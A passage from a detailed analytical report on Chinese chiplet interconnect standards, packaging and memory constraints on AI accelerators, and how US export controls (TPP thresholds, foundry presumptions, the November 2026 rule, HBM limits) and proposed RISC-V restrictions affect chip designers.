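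The Institute of Computing Technology, which also leads the XiangShan project, has tried using many more dies made on a much older process. *The Big Chip* (2023) proposes joining dies to get past the area limit of a single die. The institute's prototype, Zhejiang, has 16 chiplets with 16 RISC-V cores each. According to The Next Platform, the chiplets sit on a shared wiring layer and all 256 cores can use the same memory. To save wiring, several signals take turns on each wire between dies. If four signals share a wire, each gets a quarter of the wire's speed, so sharing wires suits a cheap package better than a fast accelerator.

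According to the South China Morning Post, the researchers say the design could grow to 100 chiplets and 1,600 cores and help train AI models. They give no speed measurement to support this, and general-purpose cores on a 22nm process would be a poor substitute for matrix engines. The prototype is more interesting as a way to learn how to connect many dies.

### China's own link standards

In December 2022 the China Electronics Standardization Association approved the country's first chiplet standard, for a "small-chip interface bus". According to announcements at the time, its maximum bandwidth was 1.6 terabits per second. A single 64-lane UCIe module could already carry over a quarter more in each direction. The Cross Information Core Technology Research Institute then developed another standard, "Advanced Cost-driven Chiplet" (ACC), with an alliance of Chinese system, IP and packaging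 companies, according to Design & Reuse. ACC is meant mainly to suit cheaper Chinese packaging.

China's national standard for connecting chiplets, GB/T 46280, came out in August 2025 and took effect on 1 March 2026. The "GB/T" prefix marks it as voluntary. Its five parts cover general principles, the protocol layer, the data link layer, and separate physical layers for ordinary and advanced packages, according to SESEC's *HiPi Forum Unveils Milestone Chiplet Interconnection Standards*. The HiPi Alliance, a Beijing industry group, led the work. Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon took part in the launch, where an SMIC representative called for a "self-reliant" chiplet industry.

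This structure resembles UCIe's three layers, but the wiring seems to differ. SAMR and SAC's *Specification for chiplet inerconnection interface* (2025), in the part on ordinary packages, gives an example with 38 signal connections in each group, while UCIe uses modules of 8 or 16 lanes in such packages. A die built for one standard would therefore need a second PHY, or one that supports both, to connect to a die built for the other. The published outline of the Chinese standard gives no top speed. The speed a Chinese designer can reach also depends on which circuits are for sale. The PHY in VeriSilicon's *UCIe SP* follows UCIe 1.1 and reaches 24 GT/s, while the latest versions of UCIe reach 64 GT/s.

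Chinese accelerator companies still work with UCIe even though China has a national standard, GB/T 46280. Biren, MetaX and Hygon helped to write a 2026 standard from the China Computer Industry Association for testing the connection between an accelerator and a communication chiplet. It takes some of its vocabulary from GB/T 46280, but the interface specifications readers must consult are UCIe 2.0 and Arm's AXI. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology have also designed an interface that carries two protocols at once and has extra support for UCIe and CXL. 何星洋 and colleagues (2025) tested it in simulation in *芯粒互联接口中多协议支持技术及标准化研究*.

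China has good reasons to write its own chiplet standard even though Alibaba and other Chinese companies belong to the UCIe Consortium. Washington could make the consortium expel them, and they would then need a domestic standard to use instead. Chinese companies can also fit a domestic standard to their own packaging without having to persuade Intel or TSMC to agree. The number of competing Chinese standards suggests that rivalry between the country's institutes and alliances is also a factor.

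China's national chiplet standard, GB/T 46280, adds to the number of standards that IP vendors have to support in a market that is still small. Foreign chiplets, tools and IP blocks mostly follow UCIe, so a Chinese company that adopted only the national standard would have fewer products to choose from. For now, it seems sensible for Chinese companies to keep designing for UCIe and treat GB/T 46280 as a fallback.

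### Whether these chips needed a standard

None of the four chips in the table needed an open link standard, because one organisation designed all the compute dies in each chip. Biren announced the BR100 only a few months after UCIe 1.0 came out, so it must have developed its link before the standard existed. RISC-V let the Big Chip team build cores without an Arm licence, but the team could have joined the cores in the same way if they had used another instruction set.

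A standard could still have saved engineering time, since a company can buy a tested UCIe circuit instead of designing one. It is much more valuable when two companies supply the dies. In 2025 the association behind the 2022 standard started a project on chiplets that connect accelerators to each other (中国电子工业标准化技术协会, 2025). China Mobile's research institute leads the drafting, with the chiplet company Kiwimoore, the server maker Inspur and ZTE. If the project succeeds, a small accelerator company could buy its network chiplet and design only the compute die. Nvidia offers something similar with NVLink Fusion, but Nvidia sets the terms.

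### Packaging capacity in 2026

Chinese packaging companies publish few figures for the advanced packages that accelerators need, but the volume can be roughly estimated from the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and assumes that one package in five fails. If each package needs 2,000 mm² of the wiring layer under the dies, about 28 fit on a wafer. Huawei would then need about 5,600 wafers a month, or roughly 4% of the capacity TrendForce estimates TSMC will have in 2026. The true figure may be lower because the Ascend 950PR's memory may not need such dense wiring.

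China should be able to expand from there. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. The memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly instead of using solder bumps. Chinese companies can still import most of the bonding machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of this equipment, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. These signs of investment don't show how many large accelerator packages Chinese factories can make or how many will work.

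Memory is a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips will use Chinese-made HBM. The rest will depend on slower memory, old stockpiles or smuggling. Huawei's 2026 production would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

Packaging could become a bigger problem as Huawei adds dies. If each die has a 98% chance of surviving assembly, 96% of two-die packages will work but only 85% of eight-die packages.

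### From joining dies to folding circuits

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic vertically, a method it calls LogicFolding. According to Tingbo He, this raised the transistor density of Huawei's 2026 phone processor from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre without a new manufacturing process. Shorter wires also improved the power efficiency of the main cores by 41%. Stacking memory on top of the logic could ease the bandwidth problem.

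The first Ascend chip to use the method, the 990, should arrive around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Large accelerator dies will be much harder to stack than phone chips. LogicFolding relies mainly on bonding whole wafers together, so manufacturers can't discard bad dies before stacking. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of the two-layer stacks will work. Epoch AI calculates that, at the same defect density, only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would work. Nvidia will probably stack its own logic in 2028, on a far denser process.

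LogicFolding also leaves less room for chiplets from other companies. UCIe is designed for dies that are each a complete product with a defined connection at the boundary. Huawei spreads a single circuit over two layers, with connections 1.5 micrometres apart, so neither layer is useful without the other. One company has to design both layers together, and a link standard wouldn't help it do that.

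## Export controls that apply whatever standards a chip uses

US export law would cover an accelerator that a German company designed with RISC-V control cores, its own matrix instructions and UCIe links between the dies, and hired TSMC to make. This would be true even if the company paid nothing to Arm or Intel and employed no Americans. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over an advanced AI chip from any country if its maker relied on certain American software, technology or factory equipment, as every advanced foundry does. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, says BIS kept this worldwide reach when it rewrote the rules in November 2026.

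Under this authority, BIS requires export licences only for some destinations and customers, and the German company can normally receive its own chips at home without one. But even if a company adopts both open standards, the controls can still affect it at every later stage, from its first software licence to its memory supply.

### Design tools and IP blocks

In 2025 the US government interrupted sales of EDA tools to China for about five weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service, Synopsys announced on 29 May that it had received a letter from BIS, and the press reported on 3 July that the restriction had ended. Because BIS wrote to the vendors instead of publishing a rule, nobody could comment in advance. Place-and-route alone takes two or three months, so a Chinese team that already had its software probably lost little time, but a team that was about to buy tools couldn't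 know how long the restriction would last.

Already having EDA software protects a customer from export controls only temporarily. The tools need a software key to run, and most customers pay for a fixed period. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) clarified that the controls extend to certain keys. A vendor barred from selling a tool to a customer therefore probably can't renew the customer's key either.

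Some older restrictions on EDA tools stayed in place after July 2025. Since 2022, vendors have needed a licence to sell China software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type TSMC uses at 2 nanometres. They also need one to sell to companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei and Biren. A new Chinese company that isn't on the list and designs for an older process can buy American tools today. It may lose that access if it succeeds, since BIS added 13 Chinese organisations to the list in October 2023 for developing advanced AI chips.

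The rules for IP blocks are less clear. A UCIe or HBM PHY reaches the customer as design files, which export law treats as technology or software. The entry for AI chips in BIS's control list mentions neither circuit, but it refers to other entries that cover technology and software associated with those chips. An American vendor therefore has to ask who the customer is and what chip the block will go into. A UCIe PHY could go into a car chip or a network switch, but an HBM PHY is more likely to be for an accelerator, because few other products use such expensive memory.

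A Chinese designer can turn to domestic vendors such as VeriSilicon, but may have to accept a slower circuit.

### How BIS measures a chip

Export control entry 3A090 covers AI chips. The first version, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in October 2022, was based on both a chip's computing speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same computing speed as its A100 but a link of 400 GB/s instead of 600 GB/s. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with two measures that don't depend on link speed.

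The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second. Datasheets count each step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the inputs. If a chip supports several number formats, the rule uses the one with the highest TPP. TPP is based on the chip's theoretical peak speed, without any gain from sparsity, so poor software doesn't lower it.

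Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, which foundries generally use at 16 nanometres and below. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives these limits, and a chip needs to meet only one row:

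| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The export-control entry covers GPUs, TPUs, neural processors and several other types of chip, and doesn't mention instruction sets. A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres, so many gaming cards are exempt. The US proposals to restrict work on RISC-V itself are separate.

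Some chips from small companies exceed the upper limit. Tenstorrent's Blackhole performs about 720 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 5,750, even though it uses cheap graphics memory and an older process. Lanxin's LX500, by contrast, performs 75 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of only 600.

### Joining two dies

A 600 mm² compute die that delivers 200 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second (200 TFLOPS) has a TPP of 200 × 16 = 3,200 and a performance density of 3,200 ÷ 600 = 5.33. If the designer sells it for data centres, it belongs in 3A090.b. The table shows what happens when the designer joins, improves or splits this die. All the dies have non-planar transistors.

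| Product | TPP | Logic area | Performance density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One die | 3,200 | 600 mm² | 5.33 | 3A090.b |
| Two of these dies in one package | 6,400 | 1,200 mm² | 5.33 | 3A090.a |
| One die, improved to 225 TFLOPS | 3,600 | 600 mm² | 6.00 | 3A090.a |
| One small die, a quarter of the original | 800 | 150 mm² | 5.33 | Neither |
| Eight small dies in one package | 6,400 | 1,200 mm² | 5.33 | 3A090.a |

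Joining two dies doubles both the TPP and the area, so the density stays the same while the TPP passes 4,800. BIS adds up the TPP of all the processing units on an integrated circuit, which it defines to include a package with several dies. This applies whether the dies communicate over UCIe, a private link or a Chinese standard. The two-die product also loses the exemption for chips that aren't meant for data centres.

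A designer can lower the density by adding silicon that does no AI arithmetic. The single die would need a density below 1.6 to fall completely outside the entry, which requires more than 2,000 mm² of logic. Adding an I/O die made on an old planar process wouldn't lower the density because its area doesn't count. Extra silicon wouldn't change the two-die product's status, since the 4,800 limit applies at any density.

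Two single-die packages on one circuit board would each stay in 3A090.b, because BIS calculates TPP for each package, but the designer would lose the fast link between the dies. The rules include performance density partly because a customer could otherwise buy many small, efficient chips and connect them into a powerful system.

A chip that stays below the limits can still need a licence. Nvidia's H20, made for China, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just outside the lower class. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway. It approved sales that August in return for 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nvidia can survive such a reversal, but a company with only one product might not.

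The January 2026 relaxation of export controls also excludes new chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, but only if the chips were already commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. Exporters must also certify that production for China won't take foundry capacity from American customers. A start-up that launches an accelerator in 2027 therefore can't qualify for case-by-case review under this rule, even if its chip is slower than the H200.

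### Why foundries assume the worst

In 2024 a teardown of a Huawei AI processor revealed a die that TSMC had made. Press reports traced it to an order from Sophgo, the Chinese company that later launched the SRM31 RISC-V server. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

A foundry can't easily tell what a customer's die is for. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the design, and performance is hard to work out from design files. BIS also worried that a customer could order a modest-looking die and have another company package it into something much more powerful. The eight small dies in the table could be ordered this way, since none is controlled by itself.

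BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof in January 2025. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-centre AI chip in 3A090.a. The January rule offered three ways to overcome this presumption:

- A designer whom BIS has approved or "authorized" attests that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits for 3A090.a.
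- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The count covers all the advanced logic dies in the finished package, so splitting a design into chiplets doesn't reduce it. The foundry can estimate a die's count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimetre. If the result is close to the limit, the foundry can make a more accurate estimate from the design files.

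The TSMC process Nvidia chose for Rubin fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, so 30 billion transistors take up only 134 mm². At that density, a package with two 600 mm² dies could contain about 270 billion. The transistor tests can therefore help the designer of a phone chip or a small inference chip, but not a company that wants to compete with Nvidia.

They are also becoming less reliable as a sign that a chip is weak. Rubin can do about 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second on roughly 1,600 mm² of silicon, or a TPP of about 87 per square millimetre. At the same performance density, a 134 mm² die would have a TPP of nearly 12,000, more than twice the limit of 4,800. A complete chip would need some of that area for connections, which would lower its TPP, but it could still exceed the limit. Passing the transistor test removes the presumption but doesn't make such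 a chip legal to ship without a licence.

### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the ways around the presumption. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves fewer options for designers in places where AI chips need an export licence. Those places now include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion to China likely.

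이 (2026), in the Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that designers based in these places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, can no longer rely on the transistor count, even if the foundry or an approved packaging company vouches for it. The change aims to stop Chinese investors from setting up a shell company in Southeast Asia and dividing an AI chip into parts that each look harmless. Small design firms without approved status had been the main users of the transistor tests.

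| Where the designer and its parent are based | Ways to overcome the presumption before | Ways since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan or a US partner such as Germany or South Korea | Designer's attestation or transistor count | The same |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Transistor count, or attestation after BIS approval | Attestation after BIS approval |
| China | Transistor count | None |

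The last row follows from the January 2025 rule, which bars companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China from becoming approved or authorized designers. If such a company wants TSMC or Samsung to make an advanced logic chip, the foundry now has to get a licence. The requirement affects much more than AI accelerators. For example, a Chinese RISC-V host CPU made on a 12-nanometre process has non-planar transistors, so a foreign foundry has to presume it is an AI chip, however slow it is. A Chinese foundry can make such a CPU, but designers lose the choice of supplier.

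Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

### What a small designer has to do

For a powerful accelerator, the presumption is correct, so no attestation can overcome it. The foundry may then need a licence to ship the chips to their designer. TSMC can generally send 3A090.a chips to an independent German company without one, but it now needs a licence or an exception to send them to a company in Singapore.

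Malaysia's large packaging industry complicates this. A licence exception for chip manufacturing lets companies send dies to many countries for further work, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept it in November. Under the January 2025 text, chips in 3A090.a qualified for the exception only if an approved or authorized company had designed them, so even a German accelerator designer may want that status.

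Until the end of 2026, designers in Taiwan and partner countries can count as authorized if they give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reports every quarter to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS (2026) moved the deadline for approval applications from April to 31 December 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorized for 180 days. A new accelerator takes a year or two to design, so a firm that applies early could lose its temporary status before it has anything to ship if BIS hasn't reached a decision by then.

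Applicants must disclose their ownership, their links to governments and armed forces, and the expected performance and use of their chips. They must also agree to on-site inspections by American officials. A company with no finished chip can apply if it has credible plans. But reviewers also consider whether an applicant has a long history of buying advanced chips, which a new firm can't have. The first list contained 33 approved designers, most of them large companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. Cerebras was the only one that had recently been an AI chip start-up.

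For a firm in a partner country, this is a smaller barrier than the HBM shortage. The firm has to pay legal fees and disclose some information, and it may face a delay. A similar firm in Singapore or Brazil faces more difficulty because it can't get the temporary authorized status and may have to persuade both BIS and a foundry that it is worth the effort. A busy foundry has little reason to spend months on a licence for a small order.

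The November rule also affects where a new firm can sell. Exporters need a licence to send AI chips to the five added countries unless the customer belongs to an American company and the exporter reports the sale. The big American cloud companies, where Nvidia's software is entrenched, qualify for this exemption. Newcomers such as Tenstorrent have instead looked for customers among governments and regional cloud operators, which don't qualify. The rule could strengthen Nvidia's position in these countries, although BIS may grant licences readily.

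A licence can also be necessary when Chinese companies use AI chips remotely. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million in one data centre or several linked ones. That equals 1,875 of the two-die packages in the example, or about 330 Nvidia B200s. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. Companies that buy a start-up's chips therefore have to check their own customers, just as companies that buy Nvidia's chips do.

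### High-bandwidth memory

BIS has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024. Exporters need a licence for any stack with more than 2 GB/s of memory bandwidth per square millimetre of its area. An HBM3E stack delivers about 1,200 GB/s from roughly 110 mm², more than five times the limit. Even HBM2, which dates from 2016, exceeds it at around 2.8 GB/s per mm².

The GDDR6 graphics memory on Tenstorrent's Blackhole is far below the limit. Each chip delivers 64 GB/s from a package of about 168 mm², or 0.4 GB/s per square millimetre. A Chinese designer can buy it freely, but would need about 19 packages to match the bandwidth of one HBM3E stack. These would take up about 3,200 mm² of circuit board, and the accelerator die would need edge space to connect to all of them.

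The HBM limit doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS judges such a product by its TPP and performance density instead. This favours foreign accelerators over Chinese ones, because a Chinese customer can get HBM inside an approved Nvidia chip but a Chinese chip designer can't buy the same stack separately.

China could avoid the restriction by making its own HBM, so the United States also restricts equipment for factories that make advanced memory. BIS first defined such memory using figures from an industry roadmap, but widened the definition in January 2025 after finding that real products differed from the roadmap's model. The definition now covers memory dies that store more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre (down from 0.288), have cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, or have more than 3,000 through-silicon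 vias, the vertical connections that link the layers of an HBM stack.

The change matters for Changxin Memory Technologies, even though the company had not been added to the Entity List as of September 2025. Controls on a factory that makes advanced memory can apply whether or not its owner is listed. Suppliers therefore have to find out which of the company's production lines will use a machine, and this may be difficult when the lines share a site.

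Chinese production is still small. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it will be enough for only about 16% of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026, so a new Chinese firm is unlikely to get much of it.

### Which inputs limit a new firm most

The ranking below is for a new company that wants to sell a competitive data-centre accelerator in quantity. The left side assumes the company is in the United States, Taiwan or a partner country, and the right side assumes it is a Chinese company that isn't on the Entity List. The ranking omits software because no supplier or government withholds it in the same way, though software may be as large an obstacle as any of those listed.

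| Rank | Outside China | Inside China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HBM: four companies used over 90% of supply by value in 2025 | Advanced wafers: TSMC needs a licence, and SMIC's best process has half the density |
| 2 | Packaging: the same four used over 90% of CoWoS capacity | HBM: Chinese stacks are enough for about 16% of Huawei's 2026 output |
| 3 | Wafers: TSMC has about 90% of the market for advanced processes | Packaging: capacity is growing, but large packages are unproven |
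| 4 | EDA tools and IP blocks: few sellers, but they want customers | EDA tools: mostly available, but the US cut them off for five weeks in 2025 |
| 5 | Approval rules for foundries: mainly paperwork | IP blocks: local versions exist but can be slower |
| 6 | Instruction set and chiplet link | Instruction set and chiplet link |

Outside China, the top three constraints are shortages of memory, packaging and wafers, which buyers can overcome by paying more or ordering early. Memory and packaging rank almost equally, since a competitive accelerator generally needs both. Wafers come third because the four big buyers used only 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025, although 3-nanometre capacity has tightened since.

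HBM supply probably limits Huawei more than wafer supply does. A new Chinese firm can accept slower memory, as Tenstorrent has, but it still needs wafers. It has to compete for them at SMIC with Huawei, which already can't make enough chips to meet demand. A foreign foundry can make the firm's chips only with a licence, which is very unlikely to be granted for a chip above the 3A090.a limits.

EDA tools rank fourth inside China only because sales are currently legal. Under a lasting ban, license keys would expire and updates would stop, moving the tools close to the top for any firm designing on SMIC's most advanced process. Packaging is harder to rank because Chinese companies publish little about how many large packages they make and how many of those work.

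## US proposals to restrict work on RISC-V

Some members of the US Congress have wanted to control RISC-V since 2023, although the instruction set is the input that least limits a new accelerator company. They were worried about China's whole chip industry, including chips for connected devices and the military, not only AI accelerators. Because nobody can withhold the specification, they proposed to regulate what Americans do with it.

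### What the lawmakers asked for

The first statements from US lawmakers about restricting work on RISC-V appeared in an October 2023 Reuters story carried by The Standard. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, wanted the Commerce Department to require any American person or company to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the Chinese Communist Party of "abusing RISC-V" to get around American dominance in chip-design intellectual property. He promised to pursue legislation if the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't act. Senator Marco Rubio, also a Republican, predicted that China would one day overtake the United States in chip design unless export controls covered open-source architectures. Senator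 Mark Warner, a Democrat, doubted that export-control law could deal with open-source technology in either chips or AI.

Only Gallagher described a specific rule, and it was very broad. "Engaging" with a Chinese organisation could mean selling it a core or answering its engineer's question on a public mailing list.

A larger group wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 1 November. In the letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) posted, they pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's rules, lets the government require licences for work with China on RISC-V "or other instruction set architecture". They asked for answers by 1 December to five questions, including how the administration would prevent China from dominating RISC-V and what Chinese RISC-V hardware would mean for the security of connected devices.

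The text in the press release, *Gallagher, Rubio, Select Committee Members Urge Sec. Raimondo to Safeguard American Chip* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023), is blunter. It says the government "should" use this power and leaves out the other instruction sets. *US lawmakers press Biden for plans on Chinese use of open chip* (Nellis, 2023) reported that the lawmakers had asked about using an existing executive order to require licences. In the posted letter, they base the licence idea on the 2018 act and mention the order, which concerns supply chains, in a separate question.

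Accounts also differ on who signed. The posted letter has 15 names, all from the House, while Nellis of Reuters counted 18 lawmakers, and the press release shows that they came from both chambers. The posted letter lacks Gallagher, Rubio and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the select committee's senior Democrat. The press release names all three but omits André Carson of Indiana, who is on the posted letter. Together the two lists name 18 people, five of them Democrats, which matches the Reuters count.

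### The Commerce Department's review

The Commerce Department replied in April 2024, more than four months after the deadline. It told the lawmakers that it was reviewing the risks and whether it had suitable powers to deal with them, according to Nellis in *US is reviewing risks of China's use of RISC-V chip technology*. The department also warned that it would have to avoid harming American companies in international RISC-V groups, because earlier controls on 5G technology had made it hard for American companies to take part in standards bodies with Chinese members.

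The review seems to have ended without any restriction. The department doesn't appear to have published its findings, and the major chip rules BIS has issued since deal with performance, memory, manufacturing and remote access. In May 2026, Google, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Microsoft still sat on RISC-V International's technical steering committee alongside Huawei, which would have been difficult under the licence requirement Gallagher wanted.

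The proposal had also lost some of its main supporters in Congress. Gallagher left in the same month as the reply, and Rubio became Secretary of State in January 2025.

### What export law can reach

Export controls normally apply to an item, such as a machine, a program or a piece of technical information. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempt "published" information, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. The RISC-V manual clearly qualifies, so an American can email it to Huawei without a licence, even though Huawei is on the Entity List. The same is generally true of an open-source core's code, however fast the core is.

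BIS can't stop publication at the source, because RISC-V International is a Swiss association. CSET concludes that the only clear option left is to control the activities of "US persons", a legal term that covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States.

A rule on US persons can apply even when no controlled item changes hands. BIS used one in October 2022 to stop Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. But the 2018 act lets BIS restrict US persons' activities only if they relate to certain areas, including weapons of mass destruction, missiles, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS would have to connect work on RISC-V to one of these. That would be fairly easy for a project with China's National University of Defense Technology and much harder for one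 with a company that makes washing machine controllers.

Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer who served in the Commerce Department under President Obama, thought a restriction was possible. He told Reuters that governments regulate open technical discussion less often than physical products, but the existing chip rules could provide a legal framework.

The table shows roughly how the current rules treat an American engineer who works on RISC-V.

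| What the engineer does | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|
| Sends Huawei the published RISC-V manual | No |
| Comments on a public draft that Huawei's engineers also read | No |
| Shares unpublished test results with Huawei in a closed standards meeting | Usually not, if the information is only lightly controlled |
| Sends Huawei the unpublished design of a core | Yes, because Huawei is on the Entity List |
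| Sends the same design to an unlisted Chinese company | Only if the core is fast enough to be on the control list, or the company has a restricted use for it, such as a military one |

Taken literally, Gallagher's proposal would require a licence in all five cases. In the first two, the government would be restricting conversation about public documents, and a court might well object. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption software, that the First Amendment protects source code. The court didn't decide whether the export rules in that case were lawful, so the precedent would make a RISC-V rule legally riskier for the government but wouldn't prohibit it.

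The last row also weakens the lawmakers' claim that RISC-V lets China develop advanced chips without the licences governments have typically required for some uses of Western chip architectures. The rule that apparently kept Arm's Neoverse V cores from Alibaba would also cover an equally fast unpublished RISC-V core. However, a university or company can publish a RISC-V core for everyone, while Arm keeps its designs private. Warner's doubts about open-source technology came closest to describing this problem.

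### The lesson from Huawei and 5G

The third row of the table depends on an exception that BIS made after a mistake. In May 2019, BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei was then playing a large part in writing the 5G standards, which engineers from competing companies met regularly to draft. An American company that explained an unpublished proposal at a meeting Huawei attended might have been exporting technology to a listed organisation. Many companies couldn't tell what was legal, so their engineers said less or stayed away, while Huawei continued to take part. CSET describes this as a temporary surrender of technological leadership.

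In June 2020 BIS allowed American companies to release lightly controlled technology to Huawei without a licence when the purpose was to develop a standard. In September 2022 it extended the allowance to software and to the other organisations on the Entity List. In July 2024, three months after the Commerce Department's reply on RISC-V, it revised the terms again so that worries about export controls wouldn't keep American companies out of legitimate standards work. The allowance would probably cover RISC-V International's working groups. The allowance doesn't let an American company help Huawei design a product, and it doesn't cover more strictly controlled technology.

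A licence requirement for RISC-V meetings would reverse a policy that BIS has spent years widening. BIS could avoid this by exempting standards work and requiring licences only for direct help to Chinese companies. But direct help that involves unpublished American technology already needs a licence if the recipient is on the Entity List. The new rule would mainly add Chinese companies that aren't on the list, and BIS can already list any it considers dangerous.

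### Testing the case for a restriction

The lawmakers' best argument is that working with Americans can teach Chinese engineers what a finished specification often leaves out, such as which alternatives a working group rejected and why. In February 2026, for example, members of the steering committee discussed why one design for matrix instructions could reach higher speeds than another. An engineer who hears such a discussion may avoid months of work on an approach that would fail.

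China's gains from these meetings are limited. RISC-V International publishes the minutes, so a Chinese company could read much of the reasoning without attending. The groups discuss the instruction set, but the knowledge that makes a core fast mostly stays inside competing companies. Expertise also flows from China, as Chinese engineers contribute to the shared compilers and publish the XiangShan core, which Americans can use.

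The lawmakers also pointed out that listed Chinese organisations were involved, but some of their examples were weak. They named Huawei's HiSilicon and the National University of Defense Technology as participants in China's own RISC-V working committee, which would keep meeting without American help. They also cited reports that Biren, a listed company, was working with RISC-V, though Biren doesn't appear to use it for AI arithmetic. Huawei's seat on the international steering committee is a better example, because American engineers there work directly with a listed company.

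Their question about connected devices raises a separate problem, the risk of back doors. Anyone can read the instruction set, so a back door would be hard to hide there and would instead be in a particular core or chip. The United States could address that risk by restricting imports of suspicious chips. Requiring an export licence for American engineers would not keep those chips out.

CSET suggests a more careful version of the security argument. RISC-V does little to undermine today's controls on AI chips, but ordinary CPUs keep getting faster and could eventually exceed those controls' performance limits too. If the US then blocked CPU exports to China, an open instruction set would help Chinese companies design replacements.

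Ordinary server processors may be close to the performance limit in BIS's entry for AI chips, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Intel's 128-core Xeon 6 has a matrix unit in each core that can do 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. At the chip's base speed of 2 GHz, this comes to about 524 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of about 4,200. It would pass the limit at 2.3 GHz. The entry doesn't name ordinary CPUs among its examples, so whether BIS controls them may depend as much on policy as on speed.

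CSET also assumed that BIS would never loosen its limits. BIS has since made it easier to sell some chips that exceed them, such as Nvidia's H200, so a ban on ordinary CPUs seems less inevitable than it did in 2023. Such a ban would make RISC-V server chips such as SpacemiT's V100 much more valuable to China.

However, restricting Americans' work on RISC-V now wouldn't take away what Chinese companies already have. The RVA23 profile and the server platform specification were both published after the letter, and together they contain most of what a designer of server CPUs needs from the standard. If American companies had withdrawn in 2023, they might have delayed this work. The main unfinished part is the matrix extensions, and a Chinese government committee is already preparing national standards that cover them.

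American software may be more valuable to China than American advice on the specification. Google has worked on Android for RISC-V, Red Hat on Linux and SiFive on compilers. This work helps Chinese server makers, whose biggest problem is immature software. Gallagher's proposal might not have blocked their access to it, because an American company could have stopped working with Chinese partners but kept publishing code that they could download. To prevent that, the government would have to stop the publication of ordinary software, which would also deprive American RISC-V companies of it.

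### What a restriction would cost

CSET mainly objects that American companies would lose influence over the standard while the work continued without them. Chinese organisations hold 12 of the 29 seats on the steering committee, and if six American members left, they would have a majority, with 12 of 23. American companies would also find it harder to notice a change to the standard that served Chinese interests or created a weakness.

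Start-ups might also move abroad, or be founded there, to avoid the rules. This risk is plausible, since RISC-V International itself left the United States partly because of similar concerns. CSET also warns that large American firms might return to proprietary instruction sets and become less competitive. That would hurt companies that sell RISC-V processors more than Nvidia, which uses RISC-V only for control.

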